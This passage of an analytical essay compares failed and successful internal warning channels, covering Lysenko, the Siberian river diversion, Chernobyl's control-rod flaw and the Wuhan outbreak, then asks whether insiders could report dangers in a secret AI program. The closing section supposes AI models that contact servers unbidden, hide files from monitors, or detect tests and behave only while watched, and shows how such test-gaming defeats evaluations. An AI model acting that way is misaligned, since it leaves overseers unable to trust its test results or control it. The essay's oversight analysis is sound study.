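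Even so, criticism reached the top of the party. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the young head of the Central Committee's science section, told party officials that Lysenko was suppressing other approaches. Lysenko then wrote to Stalin, complained of persecution and offered to resign, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*.

### August 1948

Stalin had already sided with Lysenko. Late in 1946 he gave Lysenko 200 grams of branching wheat, a type with several ears on one stalk, and Lysenko promised to use it to breed a crop that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare. Ordinary wheat yielded 700 or 800. The promise was attractive because a famine had just killed about two million people, but earlier attempts to grow branching wheat on farms had failed. In October 1947 Lysenko wrote to Stalin about his progress and asked for protection from the geneticists.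 Stalin replied within four days that the future belonged to Michurin, the dead fruit breeder whose name Lysenko used for his doctrine.

Stalin also edited the report Lysenko was to give at a special session of the agricultural academy. He deleted a section on the falsity of "bourgeois" biology and replaced the contrast between bourgeois and materialist science with one between reactionary and progressive science, according to *August 1948 Session of VASKhNIL*. He wrote "Ha-ha-ha! And what about mathematics?" beside the claim that every science has a class character. The comment shows that he read the draft critically, though he seems to have criticized its philosophy and not the claims about wheat. *Stalin och Lysenko* (Medvedev, 2003) says that Lysenko came to the Kremlin for Stalin's approval on the evening of 27 July, four days before the session opened.

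About 700 people attended the session. Lysenko spoke for the whole of the first day, and on the second he took them to see the branching wheat at his experimental farm. Like Mao's tours of the model fields, the visit gave them little information. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics, and some of them still thought the party would not decide a scientific question. At the end, in remarks printed as *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), Lysenko answered a written question about the Central Committee's attitude by saying that the committee had examined and approved his report.

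After Lysenko's announcement, everyone at the session knew what the leadership thought, whereas the yes-men in Prendergast's model have to guess their boss's view. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four more later. Only Joseph Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him.

Zhdanov also recanted, but only partly, in a letter to Stalin that *Pravda* published during the session. *Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee* still criticized Lysenko for producing no important crop varieties and for leading agricultural science weakly. *Pravda*'s readers could therefore learn that the man now in charge of Soviet biology had failed at its main practical task.

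Universities dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, 66 of them professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their posts or were demoted. On 26 August the Academy of Sciences adopted the official position in a resolution that condemned genetics as "anti-national" (reprinted in *Party Control of Science-Genetics*, 1948). Its president, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, was Nikolai Vavilov's brother, and he wrote in his diary that it was all "so sad and shameful". Because he agreed in public, he could handle the Academy's purge himself, and fewer people lost their jobs there than in the universities.

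Scientists who adapted in this way also distorted the evidence available to officials. Pavel Lukyanenko had bred a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods, but he told the session that he had used Michurin's. When farms did well with his wheat, officials would have credited Lysenko's biology.

In East Germany, the plant geneticist Hans Stubbe found a safer way to disagree. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* describes how he declared that Lysenko was bound to be right and that the rest of the world only needed more proof. His group then repeated the experiments under careful controls and kept getting the opposite results. This worked partly because the East German authorities had their own doubts. Unlike most Soviet geneticists, Stubbe also kept control of his institute.

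### Why physicists escaped

Soviet philosophers, and some physicists, had long attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist", by which they meant that the theories denied the reality of matter. Late in 1948 *Time* reported that physicists, whom the authorities had left alone while they worked on the bomb, were coming under pressure too. Officials planned a national conference for March 1949 that could have done to physics what the August session had done to biology. The organisers met more than forty times to prepare it, but the government cancelled it at the last moment.

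The usual explanation for why Soviet physics escaped the fate of genetics is that the state needed physicists to build the atomic bomb. The historian David Holloway relates a story in which Beria asked Kurchatov whether physics could do without relativity and quantum mechanics. Kurchatov said that without them there would be no bomb, and Stalin decided to leave the physicists in peace, adding that he could always shoot them later. The story reached historians by word of mouth, so the details are uncertain. But *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) presents extensive evidence that physicists used their military importance as protection.

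Kojevnikov (1996) compares such meetings to games borrowed from party life, with fairly clear rules of confrontation but no fixed result. On this view, the physicists might have won, or at least avoided a clear defeat, even without a call from Beria. Physics also had no figure like Lysenko, and Aleksandrov thought an impostor would find it much harder to pass as an expert in physics than in biology.

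A chemistry conference in 1951 condemned the theory of resonance in chemical bonds, but refused to put the field under Gennady Chelintsev, who had led the attack and had a rival theory. Chemists were less protected by nuclear weapons work than physicists were, but they still kept control of most of their science. The bomb probably explains why the government called off the physics conference so abruptly, but it does not fully explain why physics and biology fared differently.

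Unlike the bomb's designers, Lysenko also never faced a single decisive test. He could blame a bad harvest on drought, sabotage or farms that had ignored his instructions, and by the next harvest he would have a new technique.

### The letter of three hundred

In his last years, Stalin began to hear about Lysenko's failures. In 1952 he allowed the *Botanical Journal* to criticise Lysenko's theory of species. One critic, Nikolai Turbin, was a surprising choice because he had become a dean in Leningrad through the purge of 1948. He attacked only the theory of species and still professed Lysenko's ideas on heredity.

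Once criticism was possible, biologists could quickly refute some of the worst claims. Olga Lepeshinskaya, an ally of Lysenko, had reported that the nucleus of a sturgeon's egg disappears and then re-forms from unstructured living matter. In 1953 T. I. Faleeva showed that the egg has to be cut into more than 200 slices for the microscope, and that the nucleus appears in only one or two of them. Lepeshinskaya had not looked at enough slices. Aleksandrov thought such experiments wasted good biologists' time, but officials and students who had learned from her textbooks needed convincing.

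Lysenko was harder to dislodge, because Nikita Khrushchev liked him and believed his new promises about yields. Biologists had written privately to party and government offices and got no answer, so Aleksandrov and two colleagues wrote a 21-page joint letter and sent it to the party's Presidium in October 1955. About 300 scientists eventually supported it, including Andrei Sakharov, Yakov Zeldovich and other physicists from the nuclear programme, whom the government could not easily replace.

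According to *Letter of Three Hundred*, Khrushchev called the letter "outrageous". An education official suggested a broad scientific discussion, expecting Lysenko's side to win, but the debate left Lysenko almost isolated among scientists. Another letter, sent to the Presidium in 1956, defended the use of physics and mathematics in biology. Lysenko resigned as president of the agricultural academy that year.

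The letter went through an internal channel and worked up to a point. The government kept it secret, and *Pravda* printed it, with cuts, only in 1989. The signatories had removed Lysenko from the presidency but had not changed Khrushchev's opinion of him, and he stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser. In 1959 the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin lost the directorship of a new institute in Novosibirsk after Khrushchev criticised him publicly. In 1961 Lysenko briefly regained the presidency.

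Genetics survived in places Lysenko did not control. Physics institutes set up genetics laboratories in 1956–57. Ichikawa, who studied the Academy's minutes, connects the return of genetics to the agenda with the nuclear programme, which needed research on how radiation affects living things. The Novosibirsk institute belonged to the Academy's Siberian branch, which was fairly independent of Moscow.

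The Academy was also protected by its practice of electing new members by secret ballot. In June 1964 Nikolai Nuzhdin, a close ally of Lysenko, stood for full membership. Sakharov and others spoke against him, and the members rejected him by a large majority. Khrushchev was furious, and Sakharov later heard that he had threatened to abolish the Academy. Many who voted against Nuzhdin would not have dared to oppose Lysenko in an open vote, but nobody could punish them individually for a secret one.

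### The farm at Gorki Leninskie

The party removed Khrushchev in October 1964, and the press began to criticise Lysenko within weeks. In 1965 the Academy sent a commission to his experimental farm outside Moscow, where he claimed to have bred cows whose milk stayed rich in butterfat from one generation to the next. The commission examined the farm's records.

It found that the farm had done well partly because it received better supplies than its neighbours. Lysenko had also removed poor milkers from the herd, which raises the average without any new principle of breeding. The high butterfat came from Jersey bulls and faded as their share of the herd's ancestry fell, much as ordinary genetics would predict. In a hypothetical case, if Jerseys give milk with 6% fat and local cows 4%, their daughters should give milk with about 5%, and the next two generations bred to local bulls about 4.5%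 and then 4.25%. Farms that had bought Lysenko's bulls to improve their herds permanently had wasted their money.

The Academy published the report, and that same year Lysenko lost his position as director of the Institute of Genetics. The records had been in the farm's offices, a short drive from the Kremlin, the whole time. If Khrushchev had let anyone examine them in 1955, a competent livestock breeder could have reviewed them in a few weeks.

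Most of those who had helped Lysenko kept their positions. The official who chaired the 1948 session was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. The authorities had corrected the mistake but did not want people to discuss how they had made it. A tacit ban on open criticism of Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s, and when Zhores Medvedev published his history of the affair abroad, the authorities confined him for a time in a psychiatric hospital.

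### A canal to Central Asia

The river project also promised to rescue farming. Soviet Central Asia grew most of the country's cotton on irrigated land, and irrigation was draining the rivers that fed the Aral Sea. Siberia's great rivers meanwhile ran north through thinly populated country into the Arctic Ocean. Planners wanted a canal some 2,400 kilometres long to carry water from the Ob and its tributary the Irtysh to the southern deserts. In its first stage it would take about 27 cubic kilometres a year, roughly 7% of the Ob's flow. A related scheme would send water from the rivers of northern Russia into the Volga and on to the Caspian Sea. (In 1971 engineers had tested nuclear explosives for digging a canal there.)

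According to Inbox.lv's *Russian scientists have found a way to redirect rivers to new regions*, a party congress decided in 1976 to start the Siberian river project, but the next ten years were mostly research and design. Its main sponsor was the Ministry of Land Reclamation and Water Management, which employed more than a million people. The ministry depended on canal building, so it had no incentive to conclude that the country had enough canals. Party leaders in Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan wanted the water. Marcy recalls in *Perestroika* that supporters said the project could turn the Soviet Union from a grain importer into an exporter.

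The project also had scientific backing. The government set up a network of research centres to study it, and the Academy's Institute of Water Problems led much of the work. In October 1980, The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets revive gigantic plan to water Asian deserts with Siberian rivers* reported that Abel Aganbegyan was promoting the plan over the objections of conservation officials. Aganbegyan, whose institute later produced the Novosibirsk Report, had joined the plan's critics by the mid-1980s.

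The canal would carry up to 1,150 cubic metres a second and cost 32.8 billion roubles, and its backers expected an annual return of up to 16%, according to the news agency Fergana. At 16%, it would earn about 5.2 billion roubles a year and pay for itself in a little over six years. If it cost twice as much and brought half the benefit, the return would fall to 4%. Qalam notes that such figures covered only construction, not the cost of moving people from flooded settlements and rebuilding their homes and workplaces.

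### Rival reviews

An expert commission at Gosplan, the planning agency, reviewed large projects before the state paid for them. Some of its members objected to the river schemes, but the commission let the planning continue. Many of the specialists who knew the most about the subject worked for the ministry or held its research contracts.

The rival review formed within the Academy of Sciences around Alexander Yanshin, a geologist and one of its vice-presidents. He headed a scientific commission on making land improvement more efficient, and in 1981 he wrote to the authorities about the dangers of diverting the rivers. His group warned the Central Committee of "catastrophic consequences", including water shortages in cities such as Omsk and Novosibirsk. Five divisions of the Academy later submitted critical opinions to the party and government, and some reported errors in the sponsors' calculations.

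The Caspian Sea had been falling for decades, and planners justified sending northern water to the Volga by predicting that it would fall further. In 1978 it began to rise. The Academy's mathematicians examined the forecasting method and concluded that it had no scientific basis. They knew less about rivers than the Institute of Water Problems did, but they could follow its equations, and their salaries and laboratories did not depend on the ministry.

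In both the Lysenko and Siberian rivers cases, the most useful critics understood the subject well enough to judge it and did not work for the organizations they were judging. Geneticists in 1948 had no such critics to turn to within biology, because Lysenko and his allies were taking over the institutes, the journals and the awarding of degrees. The physicists who signed the 1955 letter against Lysenko came closest to filling that role.

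### What stopped the project

The draft of the next five-year plan, published in November 1985, still provided for work on the northern rivers. The final text, which a party congress approved in March 1986, called only for more study. In August the Politburo ended work on both schemes.

The Chernobyl accident did not start the leadership's retreat from the Siberian river diversion, although this is a popular explanation. The retreat had begun before the reactor exploded in April 1986. The accident was expensive and made environmental warnings harder to dismiss, but at most it hastened a decision already under way.

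It is harder to choose among the other causes, because several changed at about the same time.

| Possible cause | 1981–84 | 1985–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical analysis by Academy scientists | Yes | Yes, from more divisions |
| Very high cost | Yes | Yes, with less money from oil |
| A new leader with less stake in the plan | No | Yes |
| An open campaign by writers and newspapers | Limited | Yes |

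Good analysis alone did not stop the river diversions. Yanshin gave his warning in 1981, but in October 1984 the Central Committee approved a large land improvement programme that still included them. The scientists' work mattered because it was ready when the leadership was looking for reasons to stop.

Cost had a stronger influence. The canal was priced at about an eighth of the state's revenue for 1978, and in the first half of 1986 the price of oil, the country's main export, fell by about half. Fergana calls the Politburo's reasons "chiefly economic". An article reposted as *Pacific use of nuclear explotions* (2025) reports that some people credit public pressure and others the expense. But the canal had always been expensive, and earlier leaders had accepted the expense.

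Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and wanted to spend money on modernising industry instead of on giant construction projects. He had run agriculture since 1978, so he shared some responsibility for the river diversion plan, but nobody would have taken criticism of it as an attack on him. The plan's regional backers had also lost influence. Moscow was investigating the Uzbek leadership over billions of roubles' worth of cotton that did not exist, which left Uzbekistan in a weak position to lobby for the diversion.

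Writers were the most visible opponents of the project. Sergei Zalygin, a novelist who had trained as a water engineer, attacked the ministry's figures, while Valentin Rasputin and Vasily Belov wrote about flooded villages and churches in the Russian north. They spoke against the project at writers' congresses in December 1985 and June 1986, and newspapers printed some of the criticism. Robert Darst's 1988 study describes how these writers, many of them Russian nationalists, and the scientists reinforced one another. The geographer Philip Micklin, who followed the projects for years, gave the critics substantial credit but also pointed to cost and the new leadership's priorities.

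The campaign does not meet the standard for outside scrutiny, because the writers belonged to an official union and editors printed their articles because the party now allowed it. But the public could read the articles, which made it harder for the ministry to revive the plan quietly. Douglas Weiner's *A Little Corner of Freedom* (1999) shows that since Stalin's time scientists had used conservation societies as one of the few places where they could express independent opinions. The 1986 protest could therefore draw on people and arguments that did not come from the new press policy.

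Lysenko's career helps to separate the last two causes. He fell in 1964–65 without any earlier public campaign, so a change of leader could be enough. But the change of leader in 1953, when Stalin died, did not remove him, because Khrushchev came to support him. A new leader gives experts a chance to be heard, but may well be drawn to the same promises as the old one.

The end of the river project was largely a success for internal reporting. Academy scientists noticed the faults and reported them in writing to the Central Committee, and the Politburo acted on them. But this took five years and a new leader who needed the money. The decision was also easy to carry out, because the main canal was still only a plan and nothing already running had to be shut down. Shutting down a working reactor that had been reported as unsafe would be much more expensive.

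The same decision ordered scientists to keep studying how to move water between regions, and the ministry kept building smaller canals until public protests stopped some of them at the end of the decade. Central Asia Climate Portal's *The project to divert Siberian rivers to Central Asia is being revived* reports that scientists at the Russian Academy of Sciences are planning a modern version of the diversion that would take water from the Ob to Uzbekistan. Goble's *Unlike in Soviet Times, Siberian River Diversion Now 'More a Political Slogan'* (2026) reports criticism from Aleksandr Puzanov, deputy director of one of the Academy's Siberian institutes. He pointed out that the Soviet government at least set up research centres to examine the question, and said that nobody has done the calculations this time.

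## Signs of technical danger inside the system: the Chernobyl reactor and the Wuhan outbreak

The Academy scientists who fought the Siberian river project did not work for the ministry that wanted it. The RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, had almost no such independent critics. The Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy was the reactor's scientific manager, and the institute's director, the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov, was also president of the Academy. But engineers inside the programme found the reactor's worst flaw more than two years before the accident. In Wuhan, doctors recognised a dangerous new pneumonia in late December 2019, more than three weeks before the government told the public that it spread between people.

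### How an emergency shutdown could raise the power

In an RBMK, water boils as it flows up through tubes of uranium fuel inside a stack of graphite. The graphite slows neutrons down, which keeps the chain reaction going, and the water absorbs some of them. Steam absorbs far fewer, so when more of the water boils, the power can rise and boil still more water.

Operators held the reaction back with 211 rods that absorb neutrons. Water also absorbs neutrons, so the designers hung a length of graphite below most of the rods to keep water from filling the channel when a rod was raised. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre-high core, with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. In an emergency shutdown, the descending graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, and the power there rose. The absorbing part of the rod entered from the top at the same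 time, but it took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

One rod made little difference, but operators sometimes raised nearly all of them. They tracked this with the reactivity margin, roughly the number of rods still in the core. *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, includes calculations made after the accident. With a margin of about 30 rods, a shutdown cut the reaction strongly. With 15, the effect was weak for the first six seconds, and with 7, the rods sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

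On the night of the accident, the staff of Unit 4 ran an electrical test at less than a third of the planned power, with nearly all the control rods withdrawn from the core. An engineer pressed the emergency button to lower them, and the power surged and destroyed the reactor. The IAEA's advisers think the rods were probably the decisive factor, though a failing pump or a broken fuel tube could have caused much the same accident. They still criticise the operators for changing the test on the spot.

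### The engineers' warnings

The first RBMK, near Leningrad, had an accident on 30 November 1975 that damaged fuel and released radioactivity. Its staff had been running it with a margin well below 15 rods. Officials blamed a badly made fuel tube. The ministry responsible for the design, which also built the country's nuclear weapons, set up a commission the following May, and its members evidently did not think the tube fully explained the accident. They asked for more work on whether the shutdown system could cope when the cooling water boiled away, and the Kurchatov Institute wanted a faster system. The designers had not built one by the time Unit 4 exploded. The people in charge of the other RBMK plants never learned the real causes of the Leningrad accident.

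In late 1983, engineers starting up a new reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and Unit 4 at Chernobyl measured the effect of the rods directly. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed up the reaction, and that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting the number that operators could raise all the way.

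The institute that designed the reactor agreed that there was a problem. In February 1984 it told all the RBMK plants that it intended to limit the number of rods fully raised at once to 150. A Soviet commission, whose 1991 findings the IAEA's advisers reprinted, calculated that this limit would still have allowed a margin of only three to five rods. Nobody adopted even this weak limit, and the advisers write that the matter was apparently forgotten.

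The first two steps therefore went easily, as engineers noticed the flaw, measured it and wrote it down. At the third step, the warning passed between institutes and plants but does not seem to have reached the Politburo. In July 1986 Gorbachev complained to the Politburo that scientists had been assuring the leadership for thirty years that the reactors were safe.

It also failed to reach the control room. The plants had the letter of February 1984, but nobody put its contents into the operating procedures. The operators had to shut the reactor down if the margin fell below 15 rods, but they thought this rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread through the core. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. An operator who broke the rule to finish a test did not know that he was disabling the reactor's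 emergency shutdown.

Nobody told the operators about the flaw. According to the IAEA's advisers, many people believed that the conditions in which it mattered would never arise. Both the advisers and the Soviet commission doubt that the designers had worked out how bad the consequences could be. An honest warning would also have been awkward, because it would have contradicted documents that the authorities had already approved. The reactor broke several of the state's own safety rules, and its designers had omitted the required list of violations from their safety report.

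It was easier to stay silent about problems because one ministry was responsible for the design and another ran most of the plants. Secrecy rules also restricted news of accidents, as they did in the research institutes. The nuclear safety regulator had been part of the design ministry until 1984, so it could hardly have provided the independent review that the IAEA's advisers think would have exposed the flaws.

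Within six weeks of the accident, the designers announced changes for the remaining reactors. Operators were to keep nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core, mostly by adjusting the switches that stopped the rods at the top, and to shut the reactor down if the margin fell below 30. These measures would have cost some money in 1984, because rods inside the core absorb neutrons, but they required no new discovery.

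### What the KGB reported

The KGB began watching the Chernobyl plant when construction had barely started. LB.ua (2026) describes a network of 17 agents and 58 "trusted individuals" there. The KGB also planned to vet 9,294 people and 40 subcontractors for concerns such as a nationalist past, German or Chinese ancestry, and contacts abroad.

These officers reported a good deal about the plant itself. The Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents on Chernobyl, 1973-1991* (2019) summarises most of the reports below.

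| Date | Subject | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| April 1973 | Concrete and reinforcement work that broke technical rules | Party leader of Kiev province |
| February 1979 | Faults in the construction of Unit 2 | Central Committee in Moscow |
| September 1982 | An accident at Unit 1 | Ukrainian Central Committee |
| March 1984 | Disintegrating concrete at Units 3 and 4 | KGB chief for Kiev and its region |
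| August 1984 | Weak pipe joints, no protective shell, no backup power for pumps | KGB office in Pripyat, the plant's town |
| October 1984 | Faults that resulted from the plant's design | KGB of Soviet Ukraine |

The warning that reached the highest level was the KGB's *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant*, a February 1979 report signed by the agency's chairman, Andropov. It listed pillars up to 100 millimetres out of place and warned that such faults could lead to accidents. According to the introduction to *KGB Report on Construction Flaws at Chernobyl*, builders had also buried damaged waterproofing on a deputy director's orders, and the Central Committee filed the report away. Andropov had told the committee that he was sending it "for purposes of information" and that the Ukrainian party leadership also knew, but neither the committee nor the Ukrainian leadership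 had been asked to act on it.

The Ukrainian leadership received word of the September 1982 accident in a routine KGB bulletin, alongside items such as the number of foreign visitors to the republic and the suspected murder of a ship's captain. A busy reader could easily have taken the accident for ordinary news.

The KGB also counted 29 emergency shutdowns at Chernobyl between 1977 and 1981. It blamed the staff for eight and technical causes for the rest. A report quoted in *Chernobyl tragedy in documents and materials* describes unreliable relays in the system that controlled the rods. The organisation that ran the plants and a design institute had been told about this several times, but neither had resolved it.

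In May 1983 Samoilov, an officer in Moscow, came closest to predicting the disaster. In *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* (1983), he called Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl the most dangerous nuclear plants in the country, because a burst pipe could contaminate a huge area and their RBMK reactors could not be fitted with a protective shell. But a shell would only have helped contain an accident, and the Soviet commission could not say how much difference it would have made in 1986.

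The following year Turko (1984), in *Report from Colonel M.A. Turko*, asked the KGB's Pripyat office to examine Units 1 and 2 with the help of specialists. He had learned that pipes at Chernobyl had ruptured and that the plant had kept running because the grid needed its electricity. He wrote six months after the designers' letter about the rods, and his information came from an investigation of the organisations that developed and used the reactors, but he did not mention the rods. Neither did Samoilov, who wrote before the tests at Ignalina. Perhaps the specialists thought the matter was in hand, or perhaps nobody asked them. An officer could see crooked pillars for himself, but he could learn about the rods only if he knew what to ask or met someone who wanted to tell him.

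In August 1986 the KGB's chairman ordered closer supervision of nuclear plants, called for more use of specialists and blamed local staff for failing to inform the centre. The blame seems somewhat harsh, because local staff had been sending warnings since 1973, though most were about construction faults, which did not cause the accident.

### A system for bypassing local officials

During the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, Chinese officials hid cases of a new and often fatal pneumonia, and the disease spread abroad. In 2004 the government launched an online system that let hospitals enter cases of infectious disease directly into a national database. A doctor who diagnosed SARS had two hours to report it. Staff at the national Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Beijing could see the entry at once, without waiting for the city and the province to pass it on. In March 2019 the CDC's director, George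 Gao, said he was confident that nothing like SARS would happen again.

The system worked best for known diseases. To cover new ones, the government had added a category called pneumonia of unknown cause. Patients qualified if they had a fever and pneumonia on an X-ray, did not have a raised white cell count, and had not improved after several days of antibiotics. The hospital's experts then had to agree that they could not explain the illness. Doctors had used the category little for years, although it detected many of the first human cases of H7N9 bird flu in 2013.

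Doctors in Wuhan noticed the new pneumonia, and on 27 December one hospital reported a cluster of cases to the district health authorities. But the *New York Times* reported in March 2020 that hospitals had let local health officials decide whether to enter the cases in the national reporting system, and that the officials had kept them out. A hospital director could technically send the news to Beijing in minutes, but the city supervised the hospital and had a say in the director's career. Unlike China's automatic pollution monitors, which took measurement out of officials' hands, the disease system made reporting faster but still depended on people's willingness to report.

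### The notices and the doctors

On 30 December the Wuhan health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the pneumonia, which it linked to the Huanan seafood market. It asked them to count their cases and forbade anyone to release information without permission. Somebody leaked the notices online that evening. According to the *New York Times*, the central health authorities first learned of the outbreak from this leak. A team from Beijing arrived the next day, and the city announced 27 cases.

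Also on 30 December, Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, sent a colleague a picture of a laboratory report with the words "SARS coronavirus". Doctors passed the picture along, and it reached Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist, who warned his former classmates in a private chat. China Media Project reports that the police reprimanded eight doctors, including Li, and that the disciplinary office called Ai in. An office meant to catch corrupt staff was used to silence someone who had correctly reported a danger. Freedom House's *Coronavirus cover-ups, disinformation, netizen pushback* adds that state media coverage of the punishments reportedly discouraged other doctors from speaking up.

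Wuhan and Hubei held their annual political meetings in the first half of January. The delegates to Wuhan's political advisory body included 16 people from the health sector, some from hospitals that were treating patients. China Media Project argues that these delegates must have known about the outbreak. The Associated Press later obtained internal bulletins showing that the national CDC registered no new cases from local officials between 5 and 17 January.

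The rules for confirming a case also helped keep the count down. For much of that time, doctors in Wuhan had to show that a patient had a link to the seafood market as well as the right symptoms. A patient who had caught the disease from a relative might not count, so even honest reporting could produce figures that made person-to-person spread hard to detect.

### Two versions by one reporter

Liao Jun, a Xinhua reporter in Wuhan, told the public that the disease did not spread between people. Kang found that she had also filed a confidential report through the *neican* system warning senior officials of a mysterious and dangerous disease. Mai reports in *Chinese journalism 'coronavirus crisis hero' comes under attack online* that officials presented her as a heroine of the crisis at a press conference in March 2020, and that internet users who remembered her public story attacked her.

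One view is that her internal report prompted Beijing to act. The political scientist Dali Yang, who has written a book about the outbreak, thinks it made officials complacent instead. The report is still secret, so outsiders cannot easily choose between these views. Both may be right, since the report could have alarmed Beijing enough to send experts while still repeating the city's assurance that there was no clear sign of spread between people. Officials might well have trusted that assurance more in a classified document than in a newspaper, although both versions probably came from the same health commission.

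The leaders must soon have had sources other than Liao's report. In China Books Review's *How Covid Wasn't Contained* (2024), Yang says the authorities had "enormously good information". Clinicians had seen SARS-like symptoms and put on protective clothing, and laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing had sequenced the virus. But officials treated any public mention of SARS as taboo.

This is broadly compatible with the *New York Times* reporting. Until 30 December, the warning failed mainly at the third step, because local officials did not pass it up. After that, Beijing had its own experts in the city, and the failure was in believing the warning and acting on it. Wuhan officials later said they had been slow partly because they needed Beijing's approval. They had an obvious motive for saying so, but their explanation fits what happened next.

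### What forced the truth out

Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan on 13 January. The next day, according to documents obtained by the Associated Press, the head of China's National Health Commission told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS and that spread between people was possible. The government warned the public on 20 January and closed Wuhan off on the 23rd. It had known for weeks that hospitals were treating patients, but a case abroad was harder to keep quiet and showed that the disease was spreading beyond Wuhan.

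Foreign evidence had the same effect in 1986. On the morning of 28 April, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant found radioactive dust that had drifted from Chernobyl. Moscow announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion. Marples (1986) notes that the radioactive cloud brought the disaster to the world's attention.

When Soviet experts explained the accident in Vienna in August 1986, they blamed the operators and did not mention the flaw in the control rods. Western analysts then tried to reproduce the accident with the data they had been given, and some found that steam alone could not easily account for the power surge. They suggested the rods as another cause. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987, at another conference in Vienna, nearly four years after the tests at Ignalina.

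The designers had about 28 months between those tests and the accident to change the rods, or at least the instructions, and a week's delay would have mattered little. In Wuhan the whole delay, from the hospital's report of 27 December to the announcement of 20 January, was only 24 days, but each day mattered more. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in 2020 that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had taken the same measures a week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had taken them three weeks earlier. A better reporting channel would probably have achieved less than that, since few governments would have closed a city of 11 million people over a few dozen known patients. But once warned, doctors could have protected themselves and residents could have avoided crowds.

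## Whether internal channels could warn of a dangerous secret AI program

People inside an AI program may have less evidence to show than the engineers at Ignalina, who could measure the fault in their reactor's control rods, or the doctors in Wuhan, who had a laboratory report to photograph. They would need to report models with dangerous capabilities, systems that act outside their instructions, and test results that make a model look safer than it is.

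A dangerous capability is the easiest kind of danger to demonstrate. If a model can break into the software that runs a power grid, its engineers can prove it to a visitor in an afternoon. But the leadership may have wanted that capability. People in a weapons project would report it to their superiors as a success, and none of them would gain by adding that the model might also break in without being told to.

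An AI system that acts outside its instructions leaves traces, such as a connection to a server nobody told it to contact. An engineer can block the server, record a bug fix and report nothing more, much as the commission on the Leningrad reactor could blame a badly made fuel tube.

Misleading test results are the hardest to report because they look like good news. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is unsafe, meaning that it would try to switch off its monitoring in 5% of test runs. The laboratory does 100 runs and sees no attempt. An unsafe model would pass by luck only 0.6% of the time, so the estimated chance that this one is unsafe falls to about 0.15%. Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that an unsafe model can detect tests and leaves the monitoring on during them. The same result then lowers the estimate only to about 7%, and another 10,000 clean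 runs would still leave it at about 7%. In both cases, the director can truthfully report that the model passed every test.

### A company, a state laboratory and a military project

The number of people who could pass on such a warning depends on who runs the program. A regulated company sells its models, so customers and rivals can examine them. A state-directed laboratory may release only some of its models. In a compartmented military project, each person learns only what the job requires. One team might find that a model hides files from its monitor while another team connects the same model to a satellite network. Only the project's head would know both facts, and he may be reluctant to report them if he has promised a completion date.

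The table gives each channel's likely reach in China. Most of it is inference from the channels' published duties and from how similar bodies have behaved.

| Channel | Regulated company | State-directed laboratory | Compartmented military project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration with the internet regulator | Yes, before public release | Only for public services | No |
| Cyber incident reports | Yes | Yes | Probably only within the military |
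| Party committee | Often, but managers tend to run it | Yes, and it shares in big decisions | Yes, inside the chain of command |
| Central inspection tours | No | Yes, every few years | The military's own inspectors |
| State security or secrecy staff | In some firms | Yes | Yes, mostly military |
| Internal-reference journalists | Yes | With the director's cooperation | Almost certainly not |
| Military representatives | On defence contracts | On defence contracts | If a contractor builds the system |
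| Independent testers and users | Yes, after release | Released models only | No |
| Outsiders harmed by an escaped system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The military project still has several internal channels, but nearly all of them end with the same few commanders.

### China's AI safety rules in late 2026

China's most developed safety channel covers companies that offer generative AI to the public. Under rules issued in 2023, they must assess their models and register them with the internet regulator. The accompanying technical standard specifies a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers sample 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate list of those it should not answer.

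The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public, so a secret laboratory would not have to register. The rules also focus on the content a model generates. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter by the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI, found that the country's first national standards on AI security dealt more with current harms than with frontier risks.

Companies do seem to have learned which content matters politically. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models identical political requests and changed only the country. Chinese-developed models refused much more often when the request concerned China. They also tended to refuse help with organising people, even for peaceful rallies in support of the government. The strictest models were not the hardest to trick, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence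 of safety even on the subjects the tests cover. (The experiments cannot show that regulation caused the pattern, since the models also differ in training data and design.)

Chinese experts have thought about more serious dangers. The standards committee TC260 first published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025 under the internet regulator's guidance. In their Carnegie Endowment article, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in the revised version about loss of control over AI and abuse of openly released models. The revised version includes a scheme for grading risks, which regulators of particular industries are supposed to adapt, but the article notes that the framework is not binding. TC260 has also published a 90-page report on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with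 little supervision. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report covers limits on how independently agents may act and ways for people to intervene.

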